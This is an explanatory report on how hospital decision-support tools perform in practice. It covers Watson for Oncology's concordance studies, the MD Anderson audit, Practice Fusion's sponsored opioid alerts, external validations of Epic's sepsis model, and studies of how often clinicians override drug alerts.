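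How often doctors agreed with Watson also varied between countries, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its advice. In an unpublished study at one Danish hospital, doctors agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital dropped the project. Elsewhere, agreement reached 96% for some cancers. Leif Jensen, who directed the Danish centre, thought Watson relied too much on American studies. Taiwanese hospitals, by contrast, used the same guidelines as American ones.

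Treatment also differed from Watson's recommendations because of local drug use and insurance coverage. Zhou and colleagues describe a Chinese lung cancer study in which agreement would have risen from 65.8% to 93.2% if Watson had offered two drugs that Chinese doctors commonly used. In South Korea, some patients with advanced rectal cancer received older chemotherapy because the national insurer did not cover the expensive drug that both Watson and their doctors recommended. Other disagreements had medical reasons, as with a Chinese patient who had both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first because they feared that the standard cancer treatment Watson recommended would make the infection spread rapidly.

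Concordance rates could also differ widely within a country. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a Chinese review with 96.9% concordance on lung cancer. Concordance largely measured how closely a hospital's patients, budget and habits resembled those in New York.

The MYCIN team's 1979 comparison with specialists was a better model. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, used a similar method at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. Edward Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN, was a co-author, and IBM paid for the study. The team paired Watson's green options with the treatments patients had received in 2017 and 2018. When they differed, a panel of the hospital's oncologists judged both without knowing which was which.

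| Result | Treatment pairs (of 313) |
|---|---|
| Identical, so not reviewed | 166 |
| Different, both acceptable | 53 |
| Only Watson's option unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the doctors' treatment unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

The panel rejected Watson's option in 75 pairs (24%) and the doctors' treatment in 47 (15%). In one lung cancer case, it rejected a combination that included bevacizumab, partly because of the risk of bleeding. "Acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practice. This definition favoured the doctors, but the team included only cases in which Watson's options were available in Thailand, which favoured Watson. A concordance study would have counted the 19 cases in which only Watson's option was acceptable as disagreements.

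Watson may have been most useful where specialists were scarce. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad, told STAT that doctors at UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no oncologists, followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Chen's company was the hospital's majority owner. Advice from New York specialists may well be better than a generalist's guess, but doctors without cancer training are also the least able to recognise a dangerous suggestion.

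IBM could have tested whether patients did better with Watson. Norden told STAT publicly that a trial was unnecessary, comparing Watson to a parachute, which nobody tests in a randomised trial. In his June slides he gave a commercial reason for not running a rigorous study, warning that it could be "embarrassing at best" and have serious consequences for the business at worst. Hospitals were already buying Watson without a trial, so IBM could lose far more sales from a bad result than it would gain from a good one.

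### The audit at MD Anderson

MD Anderson Cancer Center, part of the University of Texas, worked with IBM on a separate Watson product called the Oncology Expert Advisor. The hospital signed the first contract in June 2012 and never put the system into clinical use. CIO, a technology magazine, reports that the parties extended the contract 12 times. The project began with one group of blood disorders, expanded to five types of leukaemia after eight months, and took on lung cancer two years later. The first contract was for $2.4 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, but IBM eventually received almost $40 million. The consultancy PwC received more than $21 million, and the total came to about $62 million.

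University auditors criticised how the hospital had spent the money. Fierce Biotech reports that the hospital awarded six of seven service agreements without competitive bidding and "consistently set" fees just below the amount that needed board approval. The hospital had also spent $11.59 million that donors had pledged but not yet paid (Dworetzky, 2017, *MD Anderson puts IBM Watson project on hold*). The university's chancellor, William McRaven, accepted that the hospital had paid contractors whether or not they completed the original work. He argued that goals inevitably shift in research, but said the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised ones.

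In 2016, the hospital replaced its old electronic health record with Epic's, and nobody adapted the Advisor to the new one. After that, even a version that gave excellent advice would not have received patient data directly. The Cancer Letter's *Is it research or run-of-the-mill IT?* (2017) reports that Lynda Chin, who had led the project, told the auditors it was donor-funded research. The project did not go through the hospital's usual approval process for IT, which might have forced an earlier decision about the change of record system. Chin's team had struggled with the old records too, because doctors' abbreviations, errors and differing styles made the notes hard for Watson to read.

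The audit is stronger evidence of poor management and a missing data connection than of bad medical advice, although people often cite the project as proof that Watson did not work. The auditors examined contracts and purchasing, and said explicitly that they were giving no opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities. IBM called the project a success and, according to MM&M, said the tool agreed with experts 90% of the time, which is another concordance figure. Yet IBM had also agreed with the university that the system was not ready for clinical use.

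Healthcare Dive reports that IBM's Watson Health scaled back part of its hospital business in 2018, citing weak demand among other reasons, and laid off staff. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

### Practice Fusion's paid alerts

Practice Fusion's alerts, by contrast, gave bad advice because a drug company had paid for it. In January 2020, the San Francisco company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. It also admitted that the opioid maker's marketing department had supplied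 the money and helped design the alert, and that it had promoted the deal by promising a good return from additional prescriptions.

The Justice Department did not name the opioid maker, but Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, pleaded guilty later that year to charges that covered its payments to Practice Fusion. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020) notes that the alerts began in 2016, the same year the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued guidelines warning of addiction and overdose. Prosecutors said the alerts were inconsistent with those guidelines.

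The government also alleged that Practice Fusion made 13 other such deals with drug companies. It said the company let sponsors choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for which doctors would see it and, in some cases, draft its wording. Practice Fusion settled these civil claims without a finding of liability. Allscripts, which bought the company in 2018, said the conduct predated its purchase, according to KFF Health News' *Health Tech Company Resolves Allegations It Helped Set Up System*.

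The pain alert worked as its designers intended, so checking for malfunctions would have found nothing wrong. A hospital that judged alerts by how often doctors followed them might have counted a high rate as a success. More convenient timing or clearer wording would have made the alert more harmful. To catch the problem, someone had to compare the advice with independent guidelines or know who had paid for the alert. The settlement required Practice Fusion to have an independent organisation approve any future sponsored alerts.

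Commercial incentives worked differently at IBM than at Practice Fusion, where the payment depended on the advice the software gave. IBM had an incentive to sell Watson before testing it thoroughly, and then to avoid a test that might hurt sales. Nothing in the reported slides suggests that anyone at IBM wanted Watson to give bad advice.

### What the documents leave uncounted

None of these documents gives an error rate. Norden's "multiple examples" might have come from a hundred recommendations or from ten thousand. In its announcement, the Justice Department says that doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts, but it does not say how many or estimate how many they would have written without the alerts. To make that estimate, researchers would have to compare these doctors with similar doctors who did not see the alerts.

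Such documents are much better evidence of what people inside a company knew, and when. In June 2017, the month of Norden's first presentation, DiSanzo told STAT that doctors would revolt if she took Watson away. An accuracy study could not have revealed the gap between what IBM was hearing privately and what it was saying publicly. But a hospital deciding whether to rely on a product also needs to know how often it is wrong, which requires someone independent of the seller to test it on real patients.

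## Accuracy measured at other hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals, and treatment works better the sooner it starts, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also appear in patients with much milder illnesses. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Several research groups have since tested it and its successor at hospitals that had not supplied Epic's original training data. The accuracy they reported ranged from no better than guessing to very good, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they counted.

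### How version 1 worked

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, describe version 1 as a penalised logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts about the patient into a probability:

probability of sepsis = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact from the record, such as the patient's age, pulse, laboratory results, existing illnesses or drugs, and each b is its weight. The drugs included antibiotics, which later proved very important. Epic fitted the weights to patients from three health systems it did not name. The "penalty" shrinks any weight that the data do not strongly support, which makes the formula less likely to pick up chance patterns.

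The model recalculates its score every 15 or 20 minutes. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher, explained in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score runs from 0 to 100 and is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Epic suggested sending an alert at a score between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital chose 6.

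Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, in a document available only to institutions with access to its customer website. The company also said, in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, that the model found about 10% more septic patients than SIRS, a checklist of temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white cell count.

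### The 2021 test at Michigan

In 2021 Singh and his colleagues published a test on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system. They reported that 2,552 of these patients had sepsis, that the model flagged 6,971 patients at a score of 6 or more, and that it missed 1,709 of those with sepsis. Subtraction gives the rest:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
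| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was therefore 33%, the specificity 83% and the positive predictive value 12%. An alert raised a patient's chance of having sepsis from 6.6% to 12.1%. The absence of an alert lowered it only to 5.4%, so clinicians should not have taken it as reassurance. The AUROC was 0.63, well below Epic's range.

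Singh's team also measured how often the model would have alerted doctors to sepsis they had missed. Of the 843 septic patients it flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. Those 183 were 7% of all the patients with sepsis, including the many whom clinicians treated in good time. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, mistakenly reported them as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed. The model must have flagged a higher share of those patients.

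Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would have missed more septic patients than the two-thirds already missed at a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Because version 1 had fixed weights, the threshold was the main thing a hospital could tune.

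The company argued more convincingly that the model would probably have caught the 183 patients, whom others might have missed. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find each one. At two minutes per check, that would be about an hour and a quarter of work per patient found, which does not seem excessive for a disease this deadly. But the benefit depends on whether staff would still check carefully after weeks of mostly false alerts.

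### Two definitions of sepsis

Epic and Michigan also defined sepsis differently. No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers must define it from patient records. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from hospital bills and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. His team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which require signs of illness in the patient's measurements.

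Singh said the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. He also said that bills are an imprecise guide because hospitals and departments fill them in differently. A study by Cull and colleagues gives his account some support. It identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, the top of Epic's range, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

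The more serious criticism is that a model trained to predict when doctors start treating sepsis learns, in part, to predict what doctors do. Singh pointed out that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, and a warning would be most valuable for the patients they miss.

### Label leakage

Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at ten o'clock, suspects an infection, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At a quarter past ten, the model's score jumps because of the new orders. At eleven, the laboratory reports a failing kidney, and the patient now meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The usual evaluation method would count this as a prediction made 45 minutes early, although the score gave the doctor no new information. This problem is called label leakage. The timing in this invented case is typical. Kamran and colleagues found that when doctors at Michigan ordered antibiotics for septic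 patients, they did so a median of 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria. In 85% of all septic cases, some sign of treatment appeared before the patient met the criteria.

To measure the effect, Kamran and colleagues calculated version 1's accuracy on 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They did this three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

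| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model's AUROC of 0.87 was high, but it included alerts about patients who already had sepsis. With only the scores from before treatment, the model did no better than guessing. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly the same rate as among all patients.

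Kamran and colleagues used a strict test that counted two diagnostic steps, blood cultures and a blood test for lactate, as signs of treatment, along with antibiotics and fluids. When they discarded only the scores that came after antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55. Epic's model also had less data early in a stay, with a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. To separate this effect from leakage, the team built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By that comparison, leakage accounts for only part of the drop between the last two rows of the table, and the shortage of early data accounts for much of the rest.

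The scoring method may also have contributed. Each patient's score was the highest recorded during the period in question. Patients without sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, so patients without sepsis had far more chances to reach a high score. This could explain why the AUROC was below 0.5, which would otherwise mean that the model ranked patients slightly backwards.

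The University of Michigan's announcement, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), said without qualification that the software cannot tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they receive treatment. This fairly describes version 1 at one hospital, but Epic had released a second version more than a year earlier.

### Differences between hospitals

Michigan's hospital treats unusually sick patients, and version 1 was more accurate at some other hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study by Lyons and colleagues of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The model was less accurate where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of patients), and 0.72 at both hospitals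 with the least (4% and 4.8%). The pattern had exceptions, since the AUROC was 0.70 at a hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2% but only 0.60 at one with a rate of 6.5%.

Prevalence alone cannot change an AUROC, so the likely reason is that hospitals with a lot of sepsis also have many other very ill patients. A person recovering from chemotherapy may have a fast pulse, low blood pressure and abnormal blood counts without having sepsis, which makes them much harder to distinguish from a septic patient than someone with a broken wrist.

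The number of alerts can also change when the mix of patients changes. Michigan Medicine reports that sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose sharply when the COVID-19 pandemic began, even though the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and had fewer patients. Kamran and colleagues note that the model separated septic patients from others about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed the change in its nurses' workload.

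*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the published tests of Epic's models and compared the results with the company's own figures.

| Epic model | Pooled AUROC in outside tests | AUROC from Epic |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index (intensive care transfer or death) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
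| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The Deterioration Index remained fairly accurate at other hospitals, which suggests that a model developed at a few hospitals can work reasonably well elsewhere, but its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across individual tests. The pooled sepsis figure covers 922,754 patients, but it deserves less confidence than a sample that large usually would, because it comes from three publications, two of which used Michigan patients from overlapping periods. The third was the study of the nine-hospital network. Patel and colleagues warn that results varied too much for an average to predict how a model will perform at any particular hospital.

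Epic did not dispute the pooled figures. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said that most of the studies covered first-generation models and that hospitals can customise the current sepsis model. The sepsis studies did all test version 1, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using that version as of August 2025.

### Version 2

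Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It replaces the single formula with gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small flowcharts, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model can learn combinations of signs, for instance that a fast pulse means more when blood pressure is falling. A hospital can also retrain it on its own patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

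Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Singh was again a co-author. Each site needed a different threshold, so the team set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of septic patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
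|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

The second row is the most encouraging. Wong and colleagues discarded every score that came after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, much as Kamran and colleagues had done, and the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Version 2's accuracy therefore mostly does not come from detecting what clinicians had already ordered. Among the septic patients it identified, the score reached the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site.

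Comparing version 2's AUROC of 0.82–0.92 with the 0.63 from 2021 exaggerates the improvement. The 2021 test covered admitted patients, whereas Wong and colleagues included everyone who came to the emergency department, many of whom went home within hours and were never likely to have sepsis. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Version 2 performed better at every site and roughly doubled the share of alerts that were correct, but three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis.

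Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 in silent mode on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but this was raised by easy cases, since 68% of the patients had gone home from the emergency department without being admitted. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A hospital that wants help with its admitted patients should expect something closer to 0.75.

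The definition of sepsis mattered here too. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients and the same scores:

| Definition | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research and used to train the model | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, the basis of US hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health monitoring | 3,881 | 0.85 |

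One definition of sepsis can count more than twice as many patients as another, so a vendor and a critic can honestly report different figures. The positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold under any definition the team used.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test for leakage. Discarding scores from after blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made little or no difference. Keeping only the scores from before the first lactate test lowered the AUROC under Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75, although a measure that gives more weight to false alarms improved. Their conclusion that accuracy did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis is therefore a little generous.

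Even these careful studies cannot show how well the model finds sepsis that doctors miss. The Sepsis-3 criteria, as Wong and colleagues applied them, count a patient as infected only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected therefore counts as not having sepsis, and any alert for that patient counts as false.

The model was also in use at Wong and colleagues' four sites, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that made the patient count as septic. That would make the model look more accurate than it is. The team found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which is somewhat reassuring. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff.

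Version 2 cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who became septic in that hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan this removed 30% of all septic patients, so a sensitivity of 60% among the rest means detecting about 42% of all septic patients.

### One score per stay or every score

Most of the figures so far use one prediction per hospital stay, based on the highest score before sepsis began. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to deal with the alerts as they come.

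In a hypothetical example, the score of a patient with sepsis crosses the threshold once, seven hours before onset, and the score of a patient without sepsis crosses it twelve times over three days. Counting by stay gives one correct alert and one false one, for a positive predictive value of 50%. Counting by score gives one correct alert and twelve false ones, which lowers the value to 8%. Sensitivity is also lower when counting by score, because 31 of the 32 scores the septic patient received in the eight hours before onset were below the threshold.

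Counting every score also requires a limit on how long after the score sepsis can develop. Counting by stay has no such limit, so an alert on Monday counts as correct if the patient develops sepsis on Thursday. When Wong and colleagues required sepsis to follow within 12 hours, the AUROC dropped to between 0.75 and 0.85, and the positive predictive value to between 3% and 5%. Staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

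Either method can be appropriate, depending on how the hospital uses the alerts. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, counting by stay comes close to what staff experience. If every high score interrupts a nurse, counting by score reflects that experience better.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations in the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. Version 2 was running there in silent mode. Its AUROC was 0.86 and its positive predictive value 14.5% when results were counted by stay. When they were counted by score, with an eight-hour limit, the AUROC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

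Tuttle and colleagues argue that the count by stay is biased in the model's favour. For septic patients, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which left out any false alarm before that window. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. At Michigan, where Kamran and colleagues studied only inpatients, the long stays of patients without sepsis probably biased the count against the model. The results from the four sites in Wong and colleagues' study fit this explanation because the AUROC was highest where patients had the fewest scores, although those sites probably also had more patients who were easy to classify.

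The Tufts result of 0.62 is still much lower than the 0.75 to 0.85 that Wong and colleagues found when they too counted every score, or the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found under Sepsis-3 with the same eight-hour limit. One reason is probably that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and then averaged them. Most sepsis begins early. At Tufts, 72% of cases began within 12 hours, and the model's scores were also highest at the start. Pooling the scores from all hours therefore rewards a model for scoring new arrivals higher than people on their third day, and a program given only the time since admission could do fairly well. An hour-by-hour comparison removes that advantage because it only compares patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time.

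Tufts also used Epic's standard version of the model without retraining it on local patients. Tuttle and colleagues expect that retraining would have helped, but the lack of it probably does not explain most of the gap. Measured per hospital stay, the Tufts model scored 0.86, well within the range of scores at the four sites that had retrained theirs.

Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, and muting then hides the later, correct alert. Wong and colleagues simulated the same rule and found far fewer alerts, but most of those left were still false. Muting may still be worthwhile, because staff can't work with 24 false alerts for every true one, but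 a hospital should test the model with the muting rule it plans to use.

### A sepsis model that travelled well

Sepsis Watch, from Duke University in North Carolina, kept its accuracy at new sites without retraining. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements in sequence so it can respond to changes in them. Duke trained it on patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used it since November 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four Ohio emergency departments. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, compared with 0.88 and 0.94 in two earlier tests at Duke.

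An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports that with thresholds set to catch 60% of septic patients, 16% to 24% of alerts were correct. This is similar to the result for Epic's version 2 when counted by stay, but the Duke team counted more strictly. They required sepsis to follow within 12 hours and muted the model for eight hours after each alert, so muting evidently does not have to ruin a model's accuracy.

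These studies cannot show whether Sepsis Watch is the better model, though it may well be. Duke's own developers tested it on old records. They used a different definition of sepsis and looked only at the first 36 hours after patients arrived at an emergency department, where Dutta and colleagues found that Epic's model also performed best. Two of the four departments were not attached to a hospital. A fair comparison would run both models on the same patients, but the Duke team did not have access to Epic's.

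Other sepsis models have also lost accuracy at new hospitals. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers a commercial model whose accuracy in two children's emergency departments was well below what the vendor had reported. Only about one visit in 300 involved sepsis, so false alarms would be hard to avoid even with an excellent model.

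### Shortcuts and proxies in other models

Label leakage is one case of a wider problem, in which a model predicts its label correctly for a reason that is useless to doctors. In a well-known example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.93 on new images from those two places, but 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

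About a third of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well by recognising the hospital, which Zech and colleagues showed a network could do almost perfectly. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.86 for pneumonia. Researchers call reliance on such cues shortcut learning. A test at a new hospital can expose it, because the shortcut stops working there.

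Testing a program at other hospitals does not help if the label it was trained to predict is wrong. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial program that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's costs as a proxy for how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 18% to 47%. The program predicted costs well, so it would have passed validation at one hospital after another if the validation also used costs. Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis carried a similar risk.

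Developers rushing to build COVID-19 models repeated many of these mistakes. By early 2021, Laure Wynants and colleagues had reviewed 232 models for *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* and found only two promising. Most of the others had unrepresentative patients, weak statistics or no proper test at another hospital. In a 2021 review of programs that read chest scans, Michael Roberts and colleagues judged that none of the 62 studies had produced anything fit for clinical use. Some developers had taken their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from young children, so a program could score well by telling adults from children.

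## Alert logs and malfunction reports

Most advice from hospital computers is much simpler than a sepsis score. When a doctor orders a drug, the health record software checks it against the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies and the usual dose limits, and interrupts with a warning if something looks wrong. Alert logs show that doctors dismiss most of these warnings, in some studies more than nine in ten, but many of the dismissed warnings needed no response.

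### Why drug warnings appear so often

When a doctor selects a drug, the program searches a database for harmful interactions with drugs the patient already takes. If it finds one, it shows an alert describing the interaction and the harm it could do. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the alert often also recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug. Allergy alerts work in much the same way.

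The lookup often leaves out information needed to judge whether a warning matters. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected the reasons doctors gave for overriding interaction alerts. Some patients had already taken the combination without trouble, or would take it only briefly. In other cases, the way the patient took the drug made an interaction unlikely, or the medication list was out of date.

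Vendors could remove the least useful warnings, but they have little reason to. A vendor may face a lawsuit if its software fails to flag a drug interaction that harms a patient, but it loses almost nothing when an alert about a harmless one takes up a few seconds of a doctor's time. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on the US government patient safety site PSNet, cites a 2016 commentary which found that developers were reluctant to remove alerts for this reason. Hospitals can be cautious too, as the psychiatrist and consultant Steven Daviss told Psychiatric News. Nobody knows how many irrelevant alerts a prescriber can tolerate, and *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* reports that many hospitals have just switched on the main alert sets that came with their software.

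In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The median clinician received 4,227 reminders about recommended care and 966 drug alerts a year. Dismissing all of them at five seconds each would take only about seven hours a year, and alert fatigue is a bigger problem for clinicians than the lost time.

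### How often clinicians override alerts

Override rates ranged from 46% to 96% across the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports a more recent rate of 98.9%, for 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023. More than half of the alerts were for opioids, and the recorded reactions were most often itching, rash and nausea. Itching and nausea are common side effects of opioids, so many of these patients were probably not allergic. But clinicians also overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions, which suggests that the recorded severity made very little difference.

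In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts. Override rates this high are not inevitable. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians accepted a much more specific alert in 63% of 2,361 instances. That alert appeared only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers, a fact that a doctor is unlikely to remember.

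The way an alert interrupts also affects the response. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. The system intercepted 97% of the prescriptions that set off a mandatory alert, 54% of those with a warning and 1% of those with a reminder. The levels covered different problems, so the format does not explain the whole difference, but the reminders did little except add to the number of alerts.

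### How many overrides were mistakes

Researchers have to read the patient's chart to judge whether an override was reasonable. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight et al., 2013) did this for 496 overridden drug interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage, and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to drugs that raise serotonin levels. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode the most alerts, so it may not represent all prescribers.

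Overrides were appropriate much less often when the warnings were about drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function. Cho and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, found that only 29% of 289 sampled overrides were appropriate.

In these two studies, doctors overrode 60% of the interaction alerts and 78% of the kidney alerts. If the samples are typical, they wrongly dismissed about 19 of every 100 interaction alerts and 55 of every 100 kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would see a modest difference and miss that most of the kidney alerts its doctors overrode were correct.

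Across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, reviewers judged 63% to 100% of allergy overrides appropriate, but 0% to 95% of interaction overrides. The wide range for interactions must partly reflect differences in the alerts and in the reviewers' standards. Reviewers could also be generous, often accepting "will monitor" as a good reason to proceed. *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology* (Grissinger, 2015) reports that when Slight and colleagues checked the charts of patients whose doctors had promised to monitor them, only 35.5% of the doctors had done so.

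Even a sensible response can count as an override. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common reason they gave was that they planned to measure the blood pressure again, which is often the right step before adding a drug.

Inappropriate alert overrides seem to harm patients. Only five of the 23 studies in the review measured harm from drugs, but Poly and colleagues list all five as finding more harm after inappropriate overrides.

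### Workload and learned irrelevance

Two common explanations for alert fatigue are that clinicians are too busy to deal with the alerts and that they learn from experience that alerts seldom matter. The remedy depends on which is right, because a lighter workload would not give clinicians more reason to act on useless alerts.

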